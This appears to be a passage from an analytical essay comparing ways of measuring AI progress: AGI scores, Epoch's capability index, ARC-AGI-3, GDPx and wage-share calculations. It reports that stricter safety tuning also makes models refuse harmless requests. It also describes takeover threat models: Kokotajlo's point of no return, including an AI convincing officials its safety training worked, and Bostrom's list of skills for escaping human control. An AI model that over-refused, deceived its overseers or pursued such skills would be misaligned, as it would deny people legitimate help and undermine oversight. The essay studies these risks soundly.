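Equal weights have few advantages beyond simplicity. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to emphasize breadth and say that other weights could be reasonable. As in the toy economy, the score also depends on how the list of abilities is divided. If the two kinds of long-term memory counted as one ability, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%. If the list left out general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics (the main things schools teach), GPT-5 would score 40%.

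The comparison between the two models is more reliable, because GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities. No set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

Whatever the weights, averaging can also hide a missing ability behind strong ones. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory storage would score 90%, although it could not retain anything it learned on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case themselves and recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities alongside the total.

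*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* changes the average instead. It writes each ability as a number *s* between 0 and 1 and uses a formula with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give more influence to the weakest abilities. Suppose a system has only two abilities, at 100% and 25%. The ordinary average is 62.5%. At *p* = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, the score is 50%, and at *p* = −1 it is 40%. The final measure avoids choosing one exponent by averaging over the whole range:

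coherence score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, using the earlier total of 58%, are:

| Exponent *p* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| **Coherence score** | **7%** | **24%** |

GPT-5's zero for memory storage accounts for most of the drop from 58% to 24%. The formula cannot handle a zero when *p* is negative, so the calculation replaces each zero with one in a million. With a floor of 1% instead, the same ten scores would give GPT-5 a coherence score of about 36%. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to tell one in a million from 1%, so the 24% largely depends on the choice of floor.

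The coherence score also rises sharply when a missing ability first appears. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would go from 58% to 61%, while its coherence score would go from 24% to about 55%. This makes sense if nearly everything worth doing requires long-term memory. But GPT-5 was useful for many tasks that fit into one session, and a system that lacks an ability could still be dangerous at tasks that don't need it.

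*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* supports its measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of the model scored 10% to 18%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance. The comparison has also become less useful as a guide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newer model scores 95.0% on the same puzzles, but that does not show that its memory and other abilities are 95% complete.

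### Comparing models with a sample of people

In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a scale for general AI that treats both performance and generality as matters of degree. It bases its levels on percentiles of human performance but does not settle which abilities to test.

In March 2026, the company's researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. The list has no separate entries for mathematics or reading. It also omits speed because speed depends partly on hardware, though the researchers recommend measuring it separately.

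To measure cognitive breadth, testers first give an AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that could not have been in its training data. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might score at the 90th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning, and the scores are kept separate because an overall total would hide that difference.

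The percentile has a clearer meaning than a score of 7 out of 10, because it is based on how real people perform. Being above the median on all ten faculties is a demanding standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would meet it. More people would actually meet it, because those who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others.

Burnell and colleagues have not yet applied the method to a model, so the profiles they show are hypothetical. They say good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also think some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to machines, and they offer their list as a starting point.

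Burnell and colleagues treat workarounds differently from the AGI score. They care about what a system can accomplish, not how, and would test a model together with its built-in tools. If it keeps good notes and consults them later, that counts as memory. They acknowledge that, oddly, a person with a calculator would then count as more intelligent. Their rule seems better for judging what AI can do in the world, because users and attackers get the whole system. The AGI score's stricter rule is more useful to a researcher who wants to know what the model itself still lacks.

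### Learning in unfamiliar settings

Both frameworks include the ability to work out something new, and progress on it was very fast in 2026. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence, introduced a benchmark with the report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a solution without help from language or factual knowledge. People can solve all of the games.

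The score depends on both success and the number of actions. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains that the penalty for extra moves is squared, so an AI that takes 100 steps where a person takes 10 scores 1%. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. OpenAI later listed scores of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 99.9% for its own GPT-6 Astra.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores under two setups, which differ in how the model keeps track of its earlier work. With the foundation's standard software, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, and at least 96.7% in that setup at every level of reasoning effort, including none. Much of the apparent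 difference in reasoning therefore came from how well the system retained its earlier thinking.

Astra also learned efficiently. In the setup with preserved reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, counting only people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games. It now regards Astra as a "step-function change" in capability, but does not claim that the model is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. The foundation thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve them with the standard software.

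A model could go from almost nothing to almost perfect on ARC-AGI-3 and gain only a few points in the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues give 4 of the 100 points to induction and 1 to adaptation, the ability to infer a hidden rule from feedback, and GPT-5 already had 2 of those 5 points. Exploring and planning in the games also draw on other abilities, which could add some points.

Solving a new game once is different from getting better at it with practice. Epoch AI tests for this improvement with EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game. The game is mostly text, so weak vision is not a serious handicap, and each playthrough takes a person two to four hours. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported no clear improvement over as many as 30 playthroughs, even though the models could take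 notes. The models also tried few of the available decks of cards. Newer models outscored older ones only because their scores started higher.

That finding soon went out of date. GPT-6 Astra's scores rose sharply when it learned to exploit one powerful card, as the best human player in Epoch's study also did. Epoch then banned the card to test broader learning. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the best models now score above the median person on average and sometimes match the top human players. The comparison group is small, just 13 people the researchers recruited through their own contacts.

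A model could still score high by playing well at the start, so Epoch AI also compares models' results after ten playthroughs with their results after two. As of October 2026, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models gained two or three. An outside audit in July concluded that the setup makes learning harder than it needs to be, and Epoch agrees that the test probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn.

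These gains would earn points for long-term memory storage only if notes count. OpenAI says that in its coding tool, Astra can also keep notes between stretches of work and search the earlier record. A tester who followed Burnell and colleagues would credit the system for this, while Hendrycks and colleagues would probably regard much of it as a workaround. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no official AGI score shows how they would grade newer systems.

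Learning after release can make pre-release safety tests less reliable. Epoch AI points out that a system could acquire dangerous capabilities through experience after its developer has tested it. A profile that listed memory separately would show a gain in the ability to learn even if the total score rose by only a few points, but it would not show which dangerous skills the system could learn. Hendrycks and colleagues define AI that could engineer a pandemic or carry out major cyberattacks separately from AGI, and say that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

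## The case for a single score from many benchmarks

Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably have divided their 100 points differently, and wage weights change with the country and the year. Some researchers avoid both problems by deriving the weights from test results. If models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on the others, the results may contain a common scale that nobody had to design.

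Another, more practical reason to combine benchmarks is that a single one can't track progress for long. Most stop being useful within a few years, and often within months, because leading models get almost everything right. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, while GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In neither case could we tell from the scores that the later model is better. Comparing two models is also hard if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

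To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their approach draws on item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. These methods usually start from answers to individual questions, but question-level results are often unavailable for AI models, so Ho and colleagues used each model's overall score on a benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach and combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

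### From test scores to capability

The ECI gives each model one number, its capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

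WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the original ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, 4.6 × 0.21 is about 0.97, and the formula gives an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML, 4.6 × 0.08 is about 0.37, which gives 59%.

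| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| **Points needed to go from 20% to 80%** | about 35 | about 13 |

The slope also affects how much each benchmark counts. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, give the standard formula for how much a question reveals about a test-taker who has a probability *P* of getting it right:

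information = slope² × P × (1 − P)

Much the same relation holds in the ECI, apart from differences in benchmark noise. ARC-AGI is therefore about seven times as informative as WeirdML about a model near 145. For a model at 170, it is only about a third as informative, because such a model should solve nearly all the puzzles. In effect, the weights depend on the model as well as the benchmark.

Benchmarks can be placed on the same scale if some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose model X has taken only an easy test and model Y only a hard one, and both scored 50%. Model Z has taken both, and scored 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, Z's capability is about 14 points above the easy test's difficulty and 14 points below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore about 28 points harder, and Y is about 28 points more capable than X,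 although X and Y have no test in common. The full calculation uses all models and benchmarks at once and also estimates the slopes.

Because the estimates depend on one another, new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Suppose more models take both tests, and their results suggest the hard one is only 20 points harder. Y's lead over X would then shrink by 8 points. Difficulty estimates are especially uncertain for new, very hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, because most models score near zero, where the curve is too flat to show how much more capable they would need to be to score 50%.

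Only differences between scores have meaning, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores have no maximum. In data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. Anthropic looks for changes in this rate in its own version of the index, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The top model in the September data, Claude Fable 5, had a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, which spans about half a year of progress.

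### Evidence for a general factor

A single scale is only useful if one number per model can predict scores on many different tests. Researchers call a scale that does this a general factor, after the similar pattern in human intelligence tests. Ho and colleagues' scale explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with results from more than 40 models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had fitted the scale to those same results.

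As a harder check, they compared the capability scores with time horizons estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Time horizons were not among the 38 benchmarks, but the capability scores explained 85% of their variation on a logarithmic scale. Individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%.

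Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs, using a rank correlation that is 1 if two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (the same analysis elsewhere counts 15). Pairs from different categories were also correlated, with a median of 0.68 in Epoch AI's summary of the results, compared with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests.

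These correlations would probably be lower among models of the same age. The models with METR results range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and the newer model would score higher on almost any test. A study of children aged 5 to 15 would find a strong correlation between height and vocabulary for the same reason, because older children are ahead in both. A developer deciding whether a new model needs extra safety tests has to compare it with recent models, and correlations across six years exaggerate how much a general score can reveal in that comparison.

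Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum captures about half of the variation. The weights are all positive, and most of the total comes from benchmarks with weights between 0.19 and 0.30, so the sum is fairly close to a simple average.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. This figure isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because the models, benchmarks and statistical methods differ. The researchers see the result partly as a criticism of current benchmarks, since tests that all measure the same thing can miss other abilities.

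Their NeuroCognition benchmark adapts three psychological tests for AI. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain any. On the hard version with images, 11 people averaged 88% from memory, while several models scored close to zero even with a full record of their earlier moves. Models' average scores on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. For picture puzzles alone, the correlation was only 0.09. With only ten models, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a strong general factor can exist alongside large gaps in particular abilities.

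The idea of applying psychologists' methods to language models is a few years older. Ryan Burnell and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) and David Ilić and Gilles Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) both found common factors behind results on different tests. Ilić and Gignac's subtitle leaves open whether the pattern indicates general intelligence or "achievement", which in psychology means what a test-taker has learned.

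### One ability or many kinds of training

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, a model has many separate abilities that developers have to work on individually, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers have the money to train for it all.

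Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others broad ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

Both explanations predict roughly the same benchmark results, but they make different predictions about untested abilities. If one general ability underlies performance on all tasks, a model with a high general score should also be good at untested tasks, including dangerous ones that its developer never meant to teach it. If developers have built up each ability separately, the score only helps predict abilities that they trained for or that rely on the same skills. General scores could then rise for years without models becoming much better at, say, solving problems in virus experiments. A company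 that specialized in biology could also produce a model with a dangerous ability and an unremarkable general score.

The second component, found after removing the general one, gives positive weights to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on models that act for the user, and this apparently did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as evidence for the contingent explanation, but only slight evidence, because the component was only borderline statistically significant.

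Stronger evidence is that developers spend heavily on specialized training material, such as practice environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to do so if training on one task improved all the others. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because they might spend this way even while getting a lot of general improvement. Even if every gain has to be paid for separately, models could keep improving at almost everything as long as developers can fund the training.

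A more direct test would check whether general scores predict results on an unusual task that no developer has trained for. Such a task is hard to identify because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Tests on which leading models do badly also attract the most attention, which distorts the picture of how often general ability fails to carry over. When ARC-AGI-3's games were new to developers, all the leading models did so badly that there were almost no differences for a general score to predict.

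Model size could also produce a general factor. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so a factor extracted from benchmark scores may mostly reflect the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examines whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are supposed to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. Kearns analyzed results from a public leaderboard with a statistical model that separates size from ability, and the dominant factor disappeared. The resulting ability estimates predicted results on unseen tests better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

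Size probably doesn't fully explain progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, and that better algorithms would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year even if developers had not increased the computing power used for training. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Even a factor that mainly reflected size could be a useful warning, because if larger models really are better at everything, a model's size is evidence about its untested abilities too.

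### How models depart from their general score

Domain indices show where a model is better or worse than its general score suggests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, its mathematics is about four months ahead of its general ability.

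In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude score higher in software than in general. Earlier Claude models were clearly weaker in mathematics, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 score within one point of their general scores in mathematics, a gap equivalent to less than a month of progress. The narrowing gap fits either explanation of the general factor, since Anthropic may have started to train harder for mathematics.

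Domain indices compare models with one another, not with people, and they can't show whether one field is advancing faster than the rest. Every index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so all of them rise at the same overall pace. If every developer's models had improved twice as fast at mathematics as at everything else, the mathematics index would look much the same. For a dangerous capability, such an index could reveal a sudden jump or one unusually good model, but it might not show a steady rise across the whole industry.

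### Choosing the benchmarks

People still choose the benchmarks, even though statistics determine their weights. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, widely used, economically valuable and not yet too easy. Economic value therefore influences its index, as it does wage weights, although the formula doesn't use wages. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably favors mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, much as splitting an ability in two would double its weight in the AGI score.

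The general index contains almost no tests of cybersecurity, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to build a separate Cyber ECI. The Cyber ECI covers some models that have no general score, such as an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialized models may score low on the general index even if they are very capable in their own field.

Developers can also influence the results by training for well-known benchmarks or publishing only their best scores. Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may make these models look closer to the leading closed ones than they are.

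Ho and colleagues checked for such effects by comparing nine recent benchmarks that major developers had reported with ten they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at the usual rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences almost as large, so this is not clear evidence of gaming. With so few benchmarks, the check could have missed a moderate effect.

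A single score summarizes safety benchmarks, which test how models behave, much less well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied eight of these benchmarks, with 134 models in the main analysis. One factor explained 47% of the variation, close to the first component's share in Epoch AI's analysis of ability. But Epoch AI found little except noise beyond a borderline second component, while the safety results required three factors, which together explained 77%.

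Those factors were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of requests whose harm depends on context. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 between two tests of harmful requests and a test that rewards answering harmless ones. A developer could therefore raise a model's score on harmful requests by making it refuse more of everything, and an average across the benchmarks would obscure the increase in refusals of ordinary users' harmless requests.

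## The case for testing dangerous tasks directly

A broad average can miss the one skill that matters for a catastrophe, so some safety researchers would test separately for each ability that could cause mass harm. They would treat a system as dangerous if it passed any one of these tests.

### Economic growth as a late signal

An early argument of this kind was against defining advanced AI by its effect on economic growth, as forecasters often did around 2020. Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that growth is only loosely connected to what matters for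 safety, which is how long people will still be able to prevent a disaster.

Kokotajlo calls the moment when people lose most of that ability the point of no return, and thinks it could easily come before growth speeds up. The argument compares two dates:

date of faster growth = date when AI gains the skills that raise output + time to deploy them

point of no return = date when AI gains the skills to seize or lock in power + time to use them

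Anyone who expects the two dates to be close together has to show that both sets of skills arrive at about the same time and that the delays are similar. Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt this. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run could guide a political faction but would be far too expensive to replace office workers. Building factories and displacing established companies takes years, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two. A hostile AI system might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that the few people who disagreed were paranoid. In a cold war, governments might also keep their best AI off the market, so it would add little to economic output.

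European expansion is a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on its ancient trend, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, another participant argued that growth was already speeding up by 1700, and Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better guide than world output.

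Christiano still expected growth to speed up first. In Kokotajlo's account of their conversation, one reason was that companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier inventions. They could then deploy each generation, and the economy could respond, before a much better one arrived.

This reply is about the delay before adoption, which doesn't affect the wage share of tasks. It doesn't answer Kokotajlo's other point, that the skills that bring power may not be the ones that earn most of the wages. Cost can also matter. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, about 300 times the average US hourly wage. This system would have a high wage share under exposure ratings but almost none under Davidson's definition, which counts a task only if adapting the workflow to AI would be profitable. A government could still easily afford to run it.

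### Narrow skills with large effects

If neither growth nor paid work in general is the right thing to watch, one alternative is the ability to automate science and technology, which Holden Karnofsky singles out in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. Progress in both depends on the number of people who can do research, and that number grows slowly. AI that could do all of the work could run many copies of itself, and some copies could work on making more and better ones. Karnofsky thinks this could produce technology capable of wiping out humanity, such as advanced bioweapons, whether people used it or AI systems with their own goals did.

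Karnofsky argues that automating research would not require artificial general intelligence, or even a single system. One AI could write papers, another could check them for errors, and a third could assign the work. Each might get an unremarkable score for cognitive breadth, even if together they automated research. Karnofsky's definition does not include a threshold for how much faster science would have to become, so a test would need a more precise standard.

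The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a longer list in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six skills that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world.

| Skill | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Becoming better at everything else |
| Strategy | Reaching distant goals despite opposition |
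| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing computers and money, escaping human control |
| Technology research | Building weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover |

Wage share measures the last of these fairly directly and the others only to the extent that someone pays for them. An AI can also use some of these skills to acquire others. If it were very good at AI research, it could give itself social skills it lacked, so a test of its social skills might soon be out of date.

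Bostrom counts a skill as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. A criminal could make good use of a model long before it reached that level, so his list of superpowers is more useful for choosing what to test than for deciding what counts as a pass.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. An elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but nothing like the power that people have over mice. If Davis is right, there may be less to fear from very intelligent AI. His objection is also a reason to measure danger by testing whether a system can carry out an attack, rather than by using a general score.

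### Three dangerous skills in the US wage bill

The wage bills of related occupations indicate roughly how much dangerous skills would add to a wage-share score. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives employment and average pay for about 830 occupations as of May 2025. Three of these use skills close to the ones that worry safety researchers: information security analysts (cyberattacks), microbiologists (biological weapons), and computer and information research scientists (AI research). The table gives the wage bill for each.

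| Occupation | Workers | Average annual pay | Wage bill | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 190,650 | $132,510 | $25.3 billion | 0.233% |
| Computer and information research scientists | 37,200 | $153,930 | $5.7 billion | 0.053% |
| Microbiologists | 18,940 | $97,600 | $1.8 billion | 0.017% |
| **All three** | 246,790 | | $32.8 billion | 0.303% |
| **All occupations** | 155,495,730 | $69,770 | $10,849 billion | 100% |

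An AI system that went from useless to perfect at all three jobs would gain 0.3 percentage points. It would gain more than twice as much by learning to do the work of human resources specialists, who together earn $74.8 billion. Current methods could not detect a 0.3-point change, because exposure estimates can differ by tens of percentage points from one method to another.

The three occupations are only rough stand-ins. Many security analysts protect networks without looking for new flaws, and most microbiologists don't work with dangerous pathogens, so the wages paid for the most relevant tasks are probably lower. But the survey leaves out the self-employed and military occupations, and it counts professors as teachers. Even a far more generous count, which includes all life scientists instead of only microbiologists and adds all data scientists, comes to $106 billion, just under 1% of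 wages.

The share won't grow much soon, either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 21% more jobs for information security analysts by 2035. If nothing else changed, their share of wages would rise from 0.23% to 0.28%.

Even the much broader ability that Karnofsky describes would raise a system's wage share only modestly. Engineers and workers in the life, physical and social sciences, including technicians, earn about 3.3% of US wages. Fully automating research would also require doing some of the work of programmers, managers and skilled manual workers, but a system could do most of the country's science and engineering and still have a wage share well below 10%.

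### The same skills in the ten-ability score

Cognitive breadth also measures dangerous abilities poorly. The AGI score has no separate category for hacking, virology, programming or AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues give all of natural science 2 points out of 100, and their sample biology question is about a textbook detail of how cells use oxygen. GPT-4 already had both points in 2023, so a newer model could learn everything virologists know without raising its natural science score. Rhythm and musical judgment are also worth 2 points together. GPT-5 had neither, so learning them would have raised its score more than learning to hack.

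Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialized professional knowledge because they want to measure what well-educated people can commonly do. CHC theory does not require this exclusion. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a standard list of 16 broad human abilities from the theory, including domain-specific knowledge, which has no separate line in the AGI score.

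Suppose GPT-5, which scores 57 points, had mastered all three dangerous jobs. If it had done so only by acquiring specialist knowledge, its score would still be 57. If the training had also closed every gap in its on-the-spot reasoning, it would have gained 3 points. Better memory could add as many as 16 more, and a hacker needs memory to keep track of a complicated network and learn from failed attempts. A rise in the memory scores might therefore be a useful warning, but a model could earn many of the same points by remembering films and grocery lists.

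If each of the three skills had its own line, with the same weight as the other ten, GPT-5 would score 44% without the skills and 67% with them. The score would then be a sensitive alarm, as equal weights were in the toy economy, but anyone with the three test results could look at them directly.

### Dangerous skills that grow out of well-paid ones

All these calculations are for a hypothetical system that acquires only dangerous skills. Supporters of wage weights can reply that real systems don't develop that way. Hacking depends heavily on programming, and companies train their models to program because customers will pay for it. If developers train models for lucrative work, wages may predict where dangerous skills will appear, even if few people earn a living from those skills.

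Programming accounts for a larger share of wages than the three dangerous jobs do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 1,687,890 software developers with average pay of $148,100. Their wages total $250 billion, or 2.30% of all wages, which is about ten times the total for information security analysts. Adding software developers to the three dangerous jobs raises their combined share of all wages from 0.3% to 2.6%.

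For a national total, 2.6 points is still a weak signal. A system might also become dangerous to computer networks long before it could do everything a software developer does. The reply works better if the model's developer looks at software work alone. If a model went from doing 20% of software developers' work to 60%, that would be a good reason to test it for hacking, although it would add only 0.9 points to the economy-wide wage share.

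Wages are a poorer guide in biology. Life scientists earn 0.38% of US wages, a sixth of what software developers earn, so a forecast based on wages would predict dangerous biological skills much later than software skills. But a drug company that buys AI may be paying for a new medicine and its patent, which can be worth far more than the salaries the AI saves. A model might also learn biology from the scientific literature without anyone training it for a particular job. AI research has a similar problem, because a company that automates its own research gets better models as well as lower labor costs.

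Some evidence suggests that dangerous skills have appeared first in fields where more wages are paid. Carter Musheno writes in a guide for CSIS that cyber threats are materializing faster than those in other fields. Musheno points to the lack of physical constraints and to AI training, which favors skills that are easy to check. A computer can check code by running it. With so few fields to compare, it is hard to separate these explanations from the effect of wages.

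### GDPx and expected revenue

In *GDPx*, a benchmark published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from a list of occupations. They focus instead on where they expect AI to earn revenue, and they expect the first trillion dollars to come from a few sectors where the best models can earn back their high cost. GDPx covers 11 fields: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI), hardware design, materials science, alignment and software engineering. It leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

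Cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement are on the list because of their commercial value, and they are also among the fields that worry safety researchers most. This gives the reply some support, since valuable fields and dangerous ones do seem to overlap, at least when value is measured by expected AI revenue instead of today's wages. But a few analysts chose these fields based on their judgment of a market that mostly doesn't exist yet, and a field could be dangerous without ever making much money.

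GDPx has 206 tasks. SemiAnalysis says on its *GDPx* site that it developed them with 14 specialist companies. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with only 12.0%. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The overall score is still an average, so it can hide a high score in one field. If the 11 fields counted equally, a model that solved every cybersecurity task and nothing else would score 9%, below the three best models at launch. Results for each field are more informative. At launch, GPT-6 Astra came third overall but was clearly the best at AI self-improvement, and almost every model scored zero in finance and law.

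Safety filters complicate the results in the fields that matter here. Some developers use classifiers to block requests that seem dangerous, and these sometimes stopped models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues found that Meta's Muse Wonder Full was the best available model for cybersecurity. They think Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology mainly because its filters were weaker. They also published a ranking that leaves out the three affected fields, and later wrote that either ranking could be considered correct.

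A model that refuses a task is as useless to a customer as one that can't do it, but the difference matters in a safety test because someone might get around the filter or steal the model. A developer that wants to know how dangerous its model could become therefore has to test it with the filters off.

### What direct tests miss and what they cost

People can only write tests for dangers that someone has foreseen. Kokotajlo's list of ways to reach the point of no return ends with "unknown unknowns", and some of the known ones are also hard to test. For example, AI might make public debate so much worse that people could no longer agree on how to govern AI, and no short test could reproduce that. A general score has an advantage for such dangers if abilities tend to rise together, though it won't show which dangerous skill has appeared.

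Like other benchmarks, direct tests become too easy. Kan and colleagues complain that the best model often scores over 50% on a new benchmark the day it comes out, and that Terminal Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents, can no longer separate the leading models. This is a serious fault in a test for ranking models, but less so in a test for danger, where full marks serve as the warning. But a safe test is usually easier than a real attack, so a model that gets full marks may or may not be dangerous. Someone then has to build a harder test while the developer decides whether to wait for it.

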